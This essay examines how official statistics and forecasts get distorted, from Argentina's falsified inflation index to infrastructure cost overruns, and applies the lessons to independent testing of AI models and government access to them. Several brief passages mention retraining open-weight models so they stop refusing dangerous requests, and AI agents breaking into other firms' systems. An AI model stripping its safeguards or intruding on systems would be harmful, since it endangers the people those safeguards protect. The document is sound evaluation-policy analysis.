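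Cavallo could also reproduce the official series quite closely by taking a third of the online inflation rate each day. He suspects that officials left the thousands of individual prices alone and reduced the total at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people saw, but he calls the exact method an open question. Bevacqua's account of her return to INDEC in December 2015 fits his suspicion fairly well. She told a radio station that the price collectors and their first supervisors were all still there but that the rest of the department was "decimated", El Cronista reported. If Cavallo is right, a large and honest field staff gives little protection when a few loyal people control the last step.

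### What exposure did not change

Cavallo began to publish daily inflation figures on a website in March 2008, 14 months after the takeover. In 2012 The Economist stopped printing INDEC's inflation rate and used one from a company he had co-founded. Even the government seemed not to believe its own number. In February 2011 the education ministry agreed to raise teachers' pay by 30%, three times the official inflation rate. The outside indexes gave people a figure they could use and made the official one hard to defend, but they did not make INDEC correct it.

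Every year of false figures made a correction more expensive, because holders of inflation-linked bonds could have sued if the government had admitted the figures were false. Foreign pressure was also weak. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP data, the first censure in the IMF's history, and gave the country until 29 September to fix them. The economy minister replied that the IMF punishes countries that don't follow its prescriptions, but he also promised a new national index, according to MercoPress' *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI* (2013). In a second statement, in December, the IMF (2013) noted that Argentina had still not adopted the measures it had called for.

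INDEC introduced the new index in February 2014. It looked much more realistic at first, showing a 3.7% rise in prices in a single month, but for 2014 as a whole INDEC reported inflation of about 24%, against private estimates of about 38%. The censure had some effect, but far less than Eurostat's review had in Greece, where lenders were waiting for accurate figures before they paid out more money. Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006 and wasn't asking for new ones.

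The false series ended when the government lost an election. AFP's *Argentina declares 'national statistical emergency'* (2015) reports that on 30 December 2015 the new president, Mauricio Macri, halted official data on inflation, GDP and poverty until INDEC could be trusted again. In the meantime the government relied on price indexes from the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis, as another El Cronista article explains. Independent measurement had at least preserved a usable record until a government wanted one.

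Bevacqua returned to INDEC as technical director and estimated that a sound index would take eight months. She was then ordered to deliver one in two. She told Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, that she had insisted the result would not be credible. By mid-February 2016 she had lost her job at INDEC for a second time, under a government that had promised honest figures. INDEC published its new index in June, and the IMF lifted the censure that November.

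### The postponed index of 2026

INDEC still weights prices by what households bought in 2004, when few Argentines paid for mobile data or streaming. It had planned to start using weights from a 2017–2018 survey on 10 February 2026. On 2 February its director, Marco Lavagna, resigned. Hours later the economy minister, Luis Caputo, said the new index would not take effect until the fall in inflation was "fully consolidated" (Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*). Caputo later acknowledged that the resignation and the delay were connected. INDEC then reported January inflation of 2.9% using the old weights.

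Caputo called the departure friendly and said there was "nothing to hide", according to Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure* (2026). The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called it renewed interference and noted that the new method had been ready for over a year. The association has the better argument. Caputo also said that the new method would make little difference, which is a reason to adopt it. If he was worried that switching would make the trend harder to follow, INDEC could have published figures from both methods for a year.

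By September the explanation had changed. President Javier Milei complained in an interview that INDEC's economic activity figures, which showed a 2.9% fall in July, were badly measured (Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026)). Two days later Ámbito's *INDEC* reported that his spokesman accepted the need for an update but ruled it out because an election year was approaching. Unlike in 2007, there is no sign that anyone has falsified prices, but an approaching election is a poor reason to keep an outdated method.

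Cavallo's index would not have detected the problem because he deliberately copied the official weights. This let him expose false prices, but his index would have reproduced any fault in the weights. An outside measurement tests only the parts of the official one that it does not reuse. Checking the 2026 decision requires combining INDEC's published prices for each category with the spending shares from the newer survey. Both are public, so anyone can do this calculation.

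### What made the outside index possible

Cavallo needed raw data that the government could not hide. Supermarkets have to show their prices to sell anything, so he could collect them without permission.

He also worked abroad, beyond the government's reach. Economists in Buenos Aires faced fines, and seven provinces that depended on federal money announced they would stop publishing their own inflation estimates. San Luis still had an index in 2015, so working abroad was not essential, but most of those working in Argentina eventually gave in to the pressure.

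Finally, INDEC's method was public, so the online index could use the official weights. The government dismissed private estimates as small and unrepresentative, but it could not easily say that about an index with those weights and thousands more prices. The online index could also be validated abroad, because other countries calculated their price indexes in much the same way.

### Open-weight and closed models

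Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model, so outsiders can test it without the developer's permission. The US Commerce Department's testing centre did not need the Chinese developer's consent to evaluate GLM-5.2, and a university in Brazil could repeat the tests to check whether the centre was fair. Neither the US nor the Chinese government could take away the university's copy. Testers can also retrain their own copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, which lets them measure what the model can do.

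OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. Once such a model is on sale, any customer can test it, but only with its safeguards switched on. If it refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester learns that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have answered without it. The company can also change the model between tests or close the tester's account. Cavallo could look at supermarket prices without the government's permission, but outsiders can't test a model before release unless the lab agrees, which is why METR depends so heavily on labs for access.

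Tests of open-weight models still give outsiders a minimum for what the best closed models can do. If a weaker, downloadable model can complete a simulated cyberattack, the best closed models probably can too. But these tests don't establish a maximum, which is mostly what a regulator needs when deciding whether to allow a release.

The US government's pre-release review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Those are the models for which outsiders are least able to check the result. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework, so outsiders cannot copy the method either. If a foreign institute reached a more alarming conclusion about the same model, American officials could attribute it to a difference in method, and nobody could show otherwise. A government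 can publish the number of test questions, the number of attempts the model gets and what counts as a pass while keeping the questions themselves secret.

### The request to keep models from UK AISI

UK AISI comes closest to having a foreign base like Cavallo's. No American official can dismiss its staff or cut its budget, but the US government can influence whether it gets any models to test.

In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the British government lobbied for an exemption, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. In early September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access beforehand, the first time it had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing (Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic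 said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include more partners.

On 24 September Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

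The security argument, that American systems should be protected first, is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because whoever gets the model first can repair their own systems or attack someone else's. But it is a better argument for delaying customers' access than for delaying access by a friendly government's testers, who might have found problems that the Americans missed.

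The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The interruption lasted 17 days counted from the Politico article, but more than a month for Mythos 5.1. Narayan said he was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

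### Several institutes, one source of access

Adding national institutes can make distortion harder if they can fail separately, since a government that pressured one would still face the others. Suppose three institutes test a dangerous model, and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger or toning it down. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 2.7%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the lab or its government withholds the model from all of them. The chance that no institute gives a warning rises to about 22%, and adding more institutes can't bring it below 20%.

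For closed American models, the second calculation is more realistic. The American centre works under voluntary agreements with the labs, and Axios reported in May that those with Anthropic and OpenAI had been updated. UK AISI needs the same companies to cooperate and, in practice, the White House not to object. An institute in Japan or Canada would be in the same position, probably with less influence in Washington.

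A second institute is still a check on pressure that comes after the testing. The officials who told the American centre in June to stop publishing its assessments could not give UK AISI the same order. The check works best if each institute writes up its results before it sees the other's. A joint report, like the one on Kimi K3 in July, gives readers a single agreed text, which hides any disagreement between the institutes about how serious the findings are.

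Governments could make access harder to withdraw. A lab could promise two institutes in different countries the same version of each model on the same day, and announce any failure to deliver. Such an announcement would have made the Mythos 5.1 decision public without a leak to Politico, though it would not have restored access. A legal right of inspection, like the one the European Commission has under the EU's AI Act, would be stronger because the company could not simply refuse. But the EU's rules apply to models on the European market, so that right may not cover a model that a lab offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

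## Forecasts made by those who need the project approved

Cavallo could expose Argentina's inflation figures because supermarkets were already displaying the prices. A forecaster has to assume the prices of 2035, and can usually choose among several defensible assumptions. Suppose an engineer estimates the cost of a tunnel by multiplying five quantities, such as its length, the rock to remove per metre and the price of labour. Few reviewers would call a 5% error in each quantity dishonest, but if all five turn out 5% higher than the engineer assumed, the tunnel will cost 28% more than the estimate (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

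The check also comes too late to affect the decision. Parliament approves the tunnel based on the estimate and learns the real cost ten years later, when the minister who wanted it has moved on. The forecaster can then blame unforeseen events, often truthfully.

### Official growth and budget forecasts

A finance minister who wants to cut taxes without cutting spending needs a forecast of strong growth. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments forecast faster growth and healthier budgets than they got.

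| Average excess optimism | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance (% of GDP) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Longer-range forecasts have larger errors, but that alone would not bias them towards optimism. In the United States and Britain, three-year budget forecasts were too favourable by around 3% of GDP, about the size of the average deficit. Both governments kept predicting that their deficits would end, but the deficits persisted. In 2001 the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of about $5 trillion.

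Some of this was bad luck, because much of the European data covers only 2001 to 2009 and so includes the financial crisis, which independent economists mostly missed too. The crisis also hit nearly every country at once, so the sample contains less independent evidence than 33 countries would normally provide.

Bad luck explains less of the forecast errors in the euro area, where members are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. When a euro country's output was 1% above trend, its two-year budget forecast was too optimistic by an extra 0.5% of GDP, about twice the effect across all 33 countries. A follow-up, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, found that every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries that had broken the limit forecast that they would soon be back under it. Roel Beetsma and two other economists have called this "planning to cheat". In the five years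 before countries joined the euro, their budget forecasts were not too optimistic, although their growth forecasts were too high. Frankel suggests that candidates had to show good results to get in, so a good forecast would not have helped them.

Frankel found that officials were too optimistic in slumps as well as in booms. During a boom, they might sincerely mistake it for a permanent improvement, but if they were just extending recent trends, they would be too gloomy in a slump.

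### Why railways cost more than planned

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. It compares each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. The final cost was higher in 86% of cases, and the average overrun was 28%. Average overruns were highest for railways, at 45%, and lowest for roads, at 20%.

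They argued that error alone could not explain this. Honest mistakes should produce about as many overestimates as underestimates. Better methods and more experience should also have improved the estimates, but they found no improvement over 70 years. They rejected sincere optimism for the same reason, since a whole profession would surely have learned from its overruns. The remaining explanations were financial and political. Contractors earn money from a railway only if it is built, and American cities compete for limited federal grants. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, but accepted that they had not conclusively proved it.

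Their most direct evidence came from interviews in the 1980s by another researcher, Martin Wachs. American planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its passenger forecasts to please a local politician.

In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) identified a serious flaw in the statistical part of the argument. Suppose a government is considering 100 railways, each of which would cost £1 billion. Honest engineers estimate £800 million for half of them and £1.2 billion for the other half, so their average estimate is right. The government builds only those with estimates below £900 million. Every railway it builds then runs 25% over budget, and nobody finds out that the other 50 estimates were too high. This could also explain why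 forecasters did not improve, because their estimates had no average error to correct. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that some promoters lie, but we cannot tell from an average overrun how many do.

Two academics in Australia, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, went much further. *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* (Forster, 2018) reports that they called Flyvbjerg's research "akin to being fake news" and said that no evidence supported delusion and deception as the main explanations. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied that biased human judgment was the root cause and that good research must measure overruns consistently. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui were wrong that there was no evidence, because Wachs had confessions. But his sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

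The size of an overrun also depends on the estimate used as the baseline. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish projects through successive national plans. Most of the cost increase came during planning, and a minority of projects caused most of it. From the final go-ahead to completion, costs rose by only 7% on average. In theory the government could cancel a project at several points, but when it revised the plan it usually dropped fewer than a handful, and often none. The first decision therefore matters most, and it is made when the estimate is roughest and a town that wants a bypass has the most to gain from a low figure.

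Selection, changes of design and political pressure probably all contribute to overruns, and nobody has worked out how much each one adds.

### Panels and budget offices

Chile depends heavily on copper, whose price swings widely. Under a rule introduced in 2000, the government must save the extra revenue it receives when the copper price or the economy is above its long-run trend. A minister who estimated these trends could spend more by raising the estimates, so two panels of outside experts make them each year, one for copper and one for the economy. The finance ministry discards the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, so it would achieve little by pressuring a single expert.

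When copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008, Chile's government saved most of the extra revenue. Its poll ratings fell very low, then reached record highs in 2009, when it spent the savings to soften a recession. Frankel gives the panels much of the credit, and notes that Chile's one-year forecasts had been too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget. But those averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels did not exist for most of that time, so we can't conclude from them that the panels cured a bias. The savings are better evidence, although a stubborn finance minister might have saved as much without the panels.

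In Britain, the chancellor made the final decisions on the Treasury's forecasts until 2010, when the government created the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to make the forecasts instead. The OBR's forecasts have still been inaccurate, since it kept expecting productivity growth to recover from the financial crisis and repeatedly had to lower its forecast, including in November 2025.

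Ministers can also influence an independent forecast through the policies they announce. The OBR has to base its forecasts on stated government policy, and for years that policy was to raise fuel duty with inflation. From 2011, chancellors cancelled the rise year after year, so the forecasts repeatedly included revenue that never arrived. Frankel describes an American version, in which politicians gave tax cuts an expiry date to make them look cheaper in the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, while openly promising to extend them.

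A budget office that reports to parliament is independent of ministers but not of their allies in parliament. The head of the Argentine Congress's budget office resigned in August 2026. Hak writes in *Congreso* that the committee chaired by Bertie Benegas Lynch, a supporter of President Milei, had ordered an audit of the office and limited the technical studies it could produce. Hak's comparison of the affair to Guillermo Moreno's interference at INDEC goes too far, because nobody has accused the budget office of publishing a false figure. Congress is entitled to audit its own staff, but the limit on studies is harder to defend, since auditors can look for mistakes without stopping the work.

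### Forecasts from the record of similar projects

Reference class forecasting replaces some of the promoter's judgment with the history of comparable projects. The forecaster collects a group of finished projects, such as 100 railways, and works out how far each one exceeded its cost estimate. If half of them ran more than 40% over, a new railway needs 40% added to its estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget. The UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* explains that the size of the addition depends on how far planning has advanced.

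Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5% on 39 transport projects approved after the change, compared with 38% on 50 large public projects before it. The two groups differ because the earlier one was not limited to transport, so Park also looked at 68 American projects from the same period that had not used the method.

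| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Projects that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |

The difference between 62% and 53% could easily be chance in samples of this size, but America's shortfall from its 70% target is much less likely to be. The study's best evidence for the method is that British budgets were as reliable as the government intended, while American budgets were less reliable than intended. But Park measured costs only after the design was complete, and so missed the planning stage, when most of the cost increase in Sweden occurred. Park also left out cancelled and unfinished projects, which excludes HS2, Britain's high-speed railway. The Institute for Government's *HS2* describes optimism bias as a perennial problem that official guidance, including guidance on reference classes,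 has tried to address.

Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into planning, doubted that it would do much where promoters deliberately lower their estimates. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work inspired it, told Park that it could correct deliberate bias too, provided an independent agency did the check. Independence is essential because a promoter who expects the Treasury to add 40% can start from a lower figure, or insist that its railway belongs in a group of cheaper ones. Eliasson adds that a general increase doesn't improve the choice between projects. If 40% is added to every railway's estimate, the one whose cost was most understated still looks cheapest.

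Since 2000, Norway has required outside consultants to review the cost estimate for every large government project before parliament votes on it. The consultants cannot have already worked on the project. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, compared 18 large road projects from before the change with 22 from after it. The average cost went from 13% over budget to 11% under, and the share of projects that ran over fell from 72% to 27%.

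Odeck and colleagues conclude that the checks reduced overruns without making the estimates more accurate. That is a little harsh, because the approved budgets are meant to be enough about 85% of the time, so most projects should finish below them. Norway still has too many overruns by that standard. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* found that about 25% of a larger group of 96 government projects ran over budget, when roughly 15% should have.

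Like the pollution audits in Gujarat, the Norwegian scheme limits the promoter's choice of who reviews the project. According to NTNU's *The quality assurance scheme*, the ministry responsible for the project and the finance ministry order the review together, and they must use one of several pre-approved groups of consultants.

### What AI leaders have reason to predict

The head of an AI company needs money from investors, who will pay more if they expect AI to do most office work in three years rather than thirty. The company head also needs governments and customers to accept each new model, and those groups want to hear that its risks are manageable. These incentives conflict when the company head predicts how powerful the next model will be, because the abilities that excite an investor may worry an official. The convenient forecast is that abilities will improve rapidly and safeguards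 will improve just as fast. Outsiders can check the forecast about abilities against test scores within months, but they may not learn that the forecast about safeguards was wrong until a safeguard fails.

In March 2025, a week after Anthropic announced raising $3.5 billion, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was now true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. It was not true of the software industry as a whole. He had not specified whose code he meant, which makes his forecast harder to check than a railway promoter's cost estimate, which is a specific sum.

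Amodei has put the chance that AI will go very badly at 25%, so AI leaders do not always play down danger. But that forecast was about the technology in general, and such a warning can make a company's products sound powerful. Permission to release a model depends on a narrower forecast about that model, and the company gains if that forecast is reassuring.

Under OpenAI and Microsoft's original agreement, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI's board declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by disputing the declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. Chile's panels serve the same purpose. No leading lab is known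 to have given outsiders a similar say over its forecasts of risk.

Labs could also start building the record that reference class forecasting needs. Before each release, a lab could state the probability of a few specific events in the following six months, such as outsiders bypassing its main safeguards or one of its agents breaking into another company's systems. An outside body would compare these forecasts with what happened. If events to which the lab gave a 5% chance happened a quarter of the time, a government could adjust the lab's next forecast upward.

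### Risk statements in a prospectus

OpenAI and Anthropic prepared for stock-market listings in 2026. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue over a false or misleading statement there without proving the company meant to deceive them. Forecasts are harder to challenge. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not false just because it proves wrong, though the company can be liable if it omits facts that undermine the opinion. Once a company is public, a 1995 law further protects its forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings.

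Investors can learn little from a cautiously worded forecast. In its 1987 share prospectus, Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel tunnel, described the building techniques as "well proven" and said its directors believed 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues regard the prospectus as deceptive because it presented the best possible outcome as the expected one. But the directors had stated only a belief, and it is difficult to prove that they didn't hold it.

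Evidence suggests that legal liability makes companies' risk statements both more informative and more formulaic. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that American companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors reacted to what they wrote. But Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu found in 2021 that judges and regulators were less likely to criticise risk sections that were long and full of standard wording. Lawyers who know this have reason to list every conceivable danger, using wording that has already held up in court.

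Liability works better for statements about events that have already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it knew the data already had been. A listed AI company would take the same risk if it wrote that its agents "could" break into another firm's servers after they had done so. Going public will therefore probably make labs more truthful about incidents than about the chance of a catastrophe. An investor who reads that AI "may cause catastrophic harm" cannot tell whether the company puts the chance at 0.1% or 10%. The law also protects investors rather than the public, who would suffer most of the damage.

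### How independent forecasters scored

Forecasters with no commercial stake have no such reason to distort their answers, and tournaments have tested their accuracy. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected a score of about 13%, and the best model got 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had improved by the second year of Steinhardt's contests, but superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) were still underestimating progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead ranks experts as less accurate than forecasters. Both reviews report that AI advanced faster than either group expected.

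A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded them for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

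The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply sceptical of new inventions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

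Forecasting from a reference class of past cases corrects for optimism about railways because railways change slowly, but it will be late whenever a trend suddenly changes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how OpenAI's models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. In December 2024, the company's o3 model scored 76%. A reference class of earlier models would have suggested a score in single figures.

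Company leaders with billions at stake therefore often predicted the speed of progress more accurately than people with nothing to gain. This may be partly because they see unreleased models. They may also have been lucky, since anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate when progress is rapid. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

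None of these scores can show whether anyone is right about the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median expert at 3%. The experts' forecasts about the mathematics olympiad were closer to the outcome, but that is very weak evidence for preferring their extinction estimate.

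## Pressure to overstate danger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the company was gambling with people's lives. Within a week the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had called for slower development, and President Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy". Some of his allies complained more specifically that people who study AI's dangers gain money, attention and influence by finding them. Such incentives can distort a conclusion as much as pressure to meet a launch date can, and analysts do sometimes exaggerate a threat, as they did in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

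### The case that researchers inflate the danger

Much of the money for AI safety research comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker linked to effective altruism. A foundation that thinks AI could kill everyone is likely to support people who look for ways it might. A researcher who finds that a danger is small weakens the case for the next grant. Over time, the field could fill with researchers who worry about AI even if nobody changed a result, just as a lab that drops strict evaluators ends up with lenient ones.

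David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, calls this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, said the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Curi and Caputo obtained a memo by one of Trump's political advisers that was circulating in the White House. According to their article, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026), the memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and places Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built the movement's network.

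Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the outside evaluators too close to the leading companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that publishes standards for independent testing. He found that many of them had grown with effective altruist funding and that the same people appeared repeatedly on their boards and elsewhere. Page Hedley, who heads one of the members, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk.

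Alarm also attracts attention. Coxon's resignation thread had 173 million views by late September, and a thread about a harmless model would have had far fewer. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was worried about AI long before he joined a lab, and that an experienced network helped him choose the timing. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere. Sacks went further, suggesting that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

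Labs may gain from warning that their models are dangerous. The warnings advertise how powerful the models are, and can lead to regulation that favours large companies. If a law required outside testing that cost $50 million a year, a lab with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

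Commercial interests can add to the pressure to overstate danger without anyone lying. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales drew support from Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and from bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. Similarly, sincere safety researchers could supply the arguments for a rule that a large company wants for its own reasons.

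### Replies to the accusation

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who has long worried about AI risk, answers that experts outside the companies are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He adds that Amodei discussed the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

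These are good answers to the charge that companies invented the danger to sell products. They are weaker against the argument about funding, because a foundation can choose whom to support and so fill a field with people who sincerely share one view. Their work would not be distorted in the strict sense, but readers would still get a one-sided selection of research.

The argument that AI labs exaggerate danger to win regulation that would hold back start-ups does not fit the labs' behaviour very well. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic does favour regulation, and gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. But the California safety law it endorsed in 2025 places its heaviest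 duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would do little to hold back start-ups.

People who accuse AI safety advocates of overstating danger have interests of their own, though knowing who funds either side would not settle whether AI is dangerous. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes their attacks as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and concluded that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had produced or amplified much of the backlash. He started from posts that attacked AI safety and did not count posts from the other side in the same way, so his figures can't show which campaign is better organised. He also found critics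 with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left.

Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes that METR works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff, and that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, who now works at Anthropic, is married to the company's president. Gyges thinks these connections make METR too weak a check on Anthropic, whereas the officials think they make evaluators too alarmist. Both could be right about different reports, but we cannot tell from the ties alone which way a report is biased.

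### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. A year later a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviets could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

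American intelligence agencies had little evidence. Spy planes had photographed only a small part of the Soviet Union, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about his missiles. The armed services also had a stake in the answer. In June 1961 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, thought there were about 120. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought there were no more than a few. In September, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, still above the true number of about four.

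The Army and Navy estimates were closest, but a low figure suited those services, so their accuracy doesn't mean they were less biased. The satellites settled the matter because their evidence did not depend on any service's budget or on Khrushchev's boasts.

### Team B

During the 1960s the agencies made the opposite mistake and repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. In the 1970s conservative critics thought the CIA was still too complacent. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outsiders write competing assessments from the same secret evidence. Two panels studied technical questions, and a third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions and became known as Team B.

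Team B's own report explained that the organisers had deliberately picked people with "a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the intelligence agencies held. One member was Daniel Graham, by then a retired general, who in Saigon in 1967 had defended a ceiling that kept estimates of enemy numbers too low. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It overstated the threat, and several of its more specific claims proved wrong.

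| Team B's claim in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had about 235 |
| They might already have deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound | No such working system came to light |
| Economic limits were not restraining their strategic forces | The CIA concluded in 1983 that weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976 |

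The submarine claim is the most revealing because no discovery could have counted against it. Team B found no sign of the system and treated that absence as a hint that the Soviets were hiding it.

Pipes maintained for the rest of his life that the panel had been right about what mattered, and that CIA analysts had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Warsaw Pact plans that became public after the Cold War give his view some support, since they included heavy early use of nuclear weapons in Europe. But the plans don't show that Soviet leaders expected to gain by starting a nuclear war, and former Soviet officials told American interviewers in the early 1990s that the leadership had regarded such a war as a catastrophe to avoid.

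The CIA may well have needed a challenge, but Team B's members were chosen for their views, which largely guaranteed that they would find a greater Soviet threat. The agency's analysts then had to defend themselves against a panel with powerful supporters. An outside panel chosen this way adds a new pressure without removing the old one. If the White House replaced today's evaluators with a panel of people known to think AI is harmless, it would make the same mistake, but with a bias toward understating danger.

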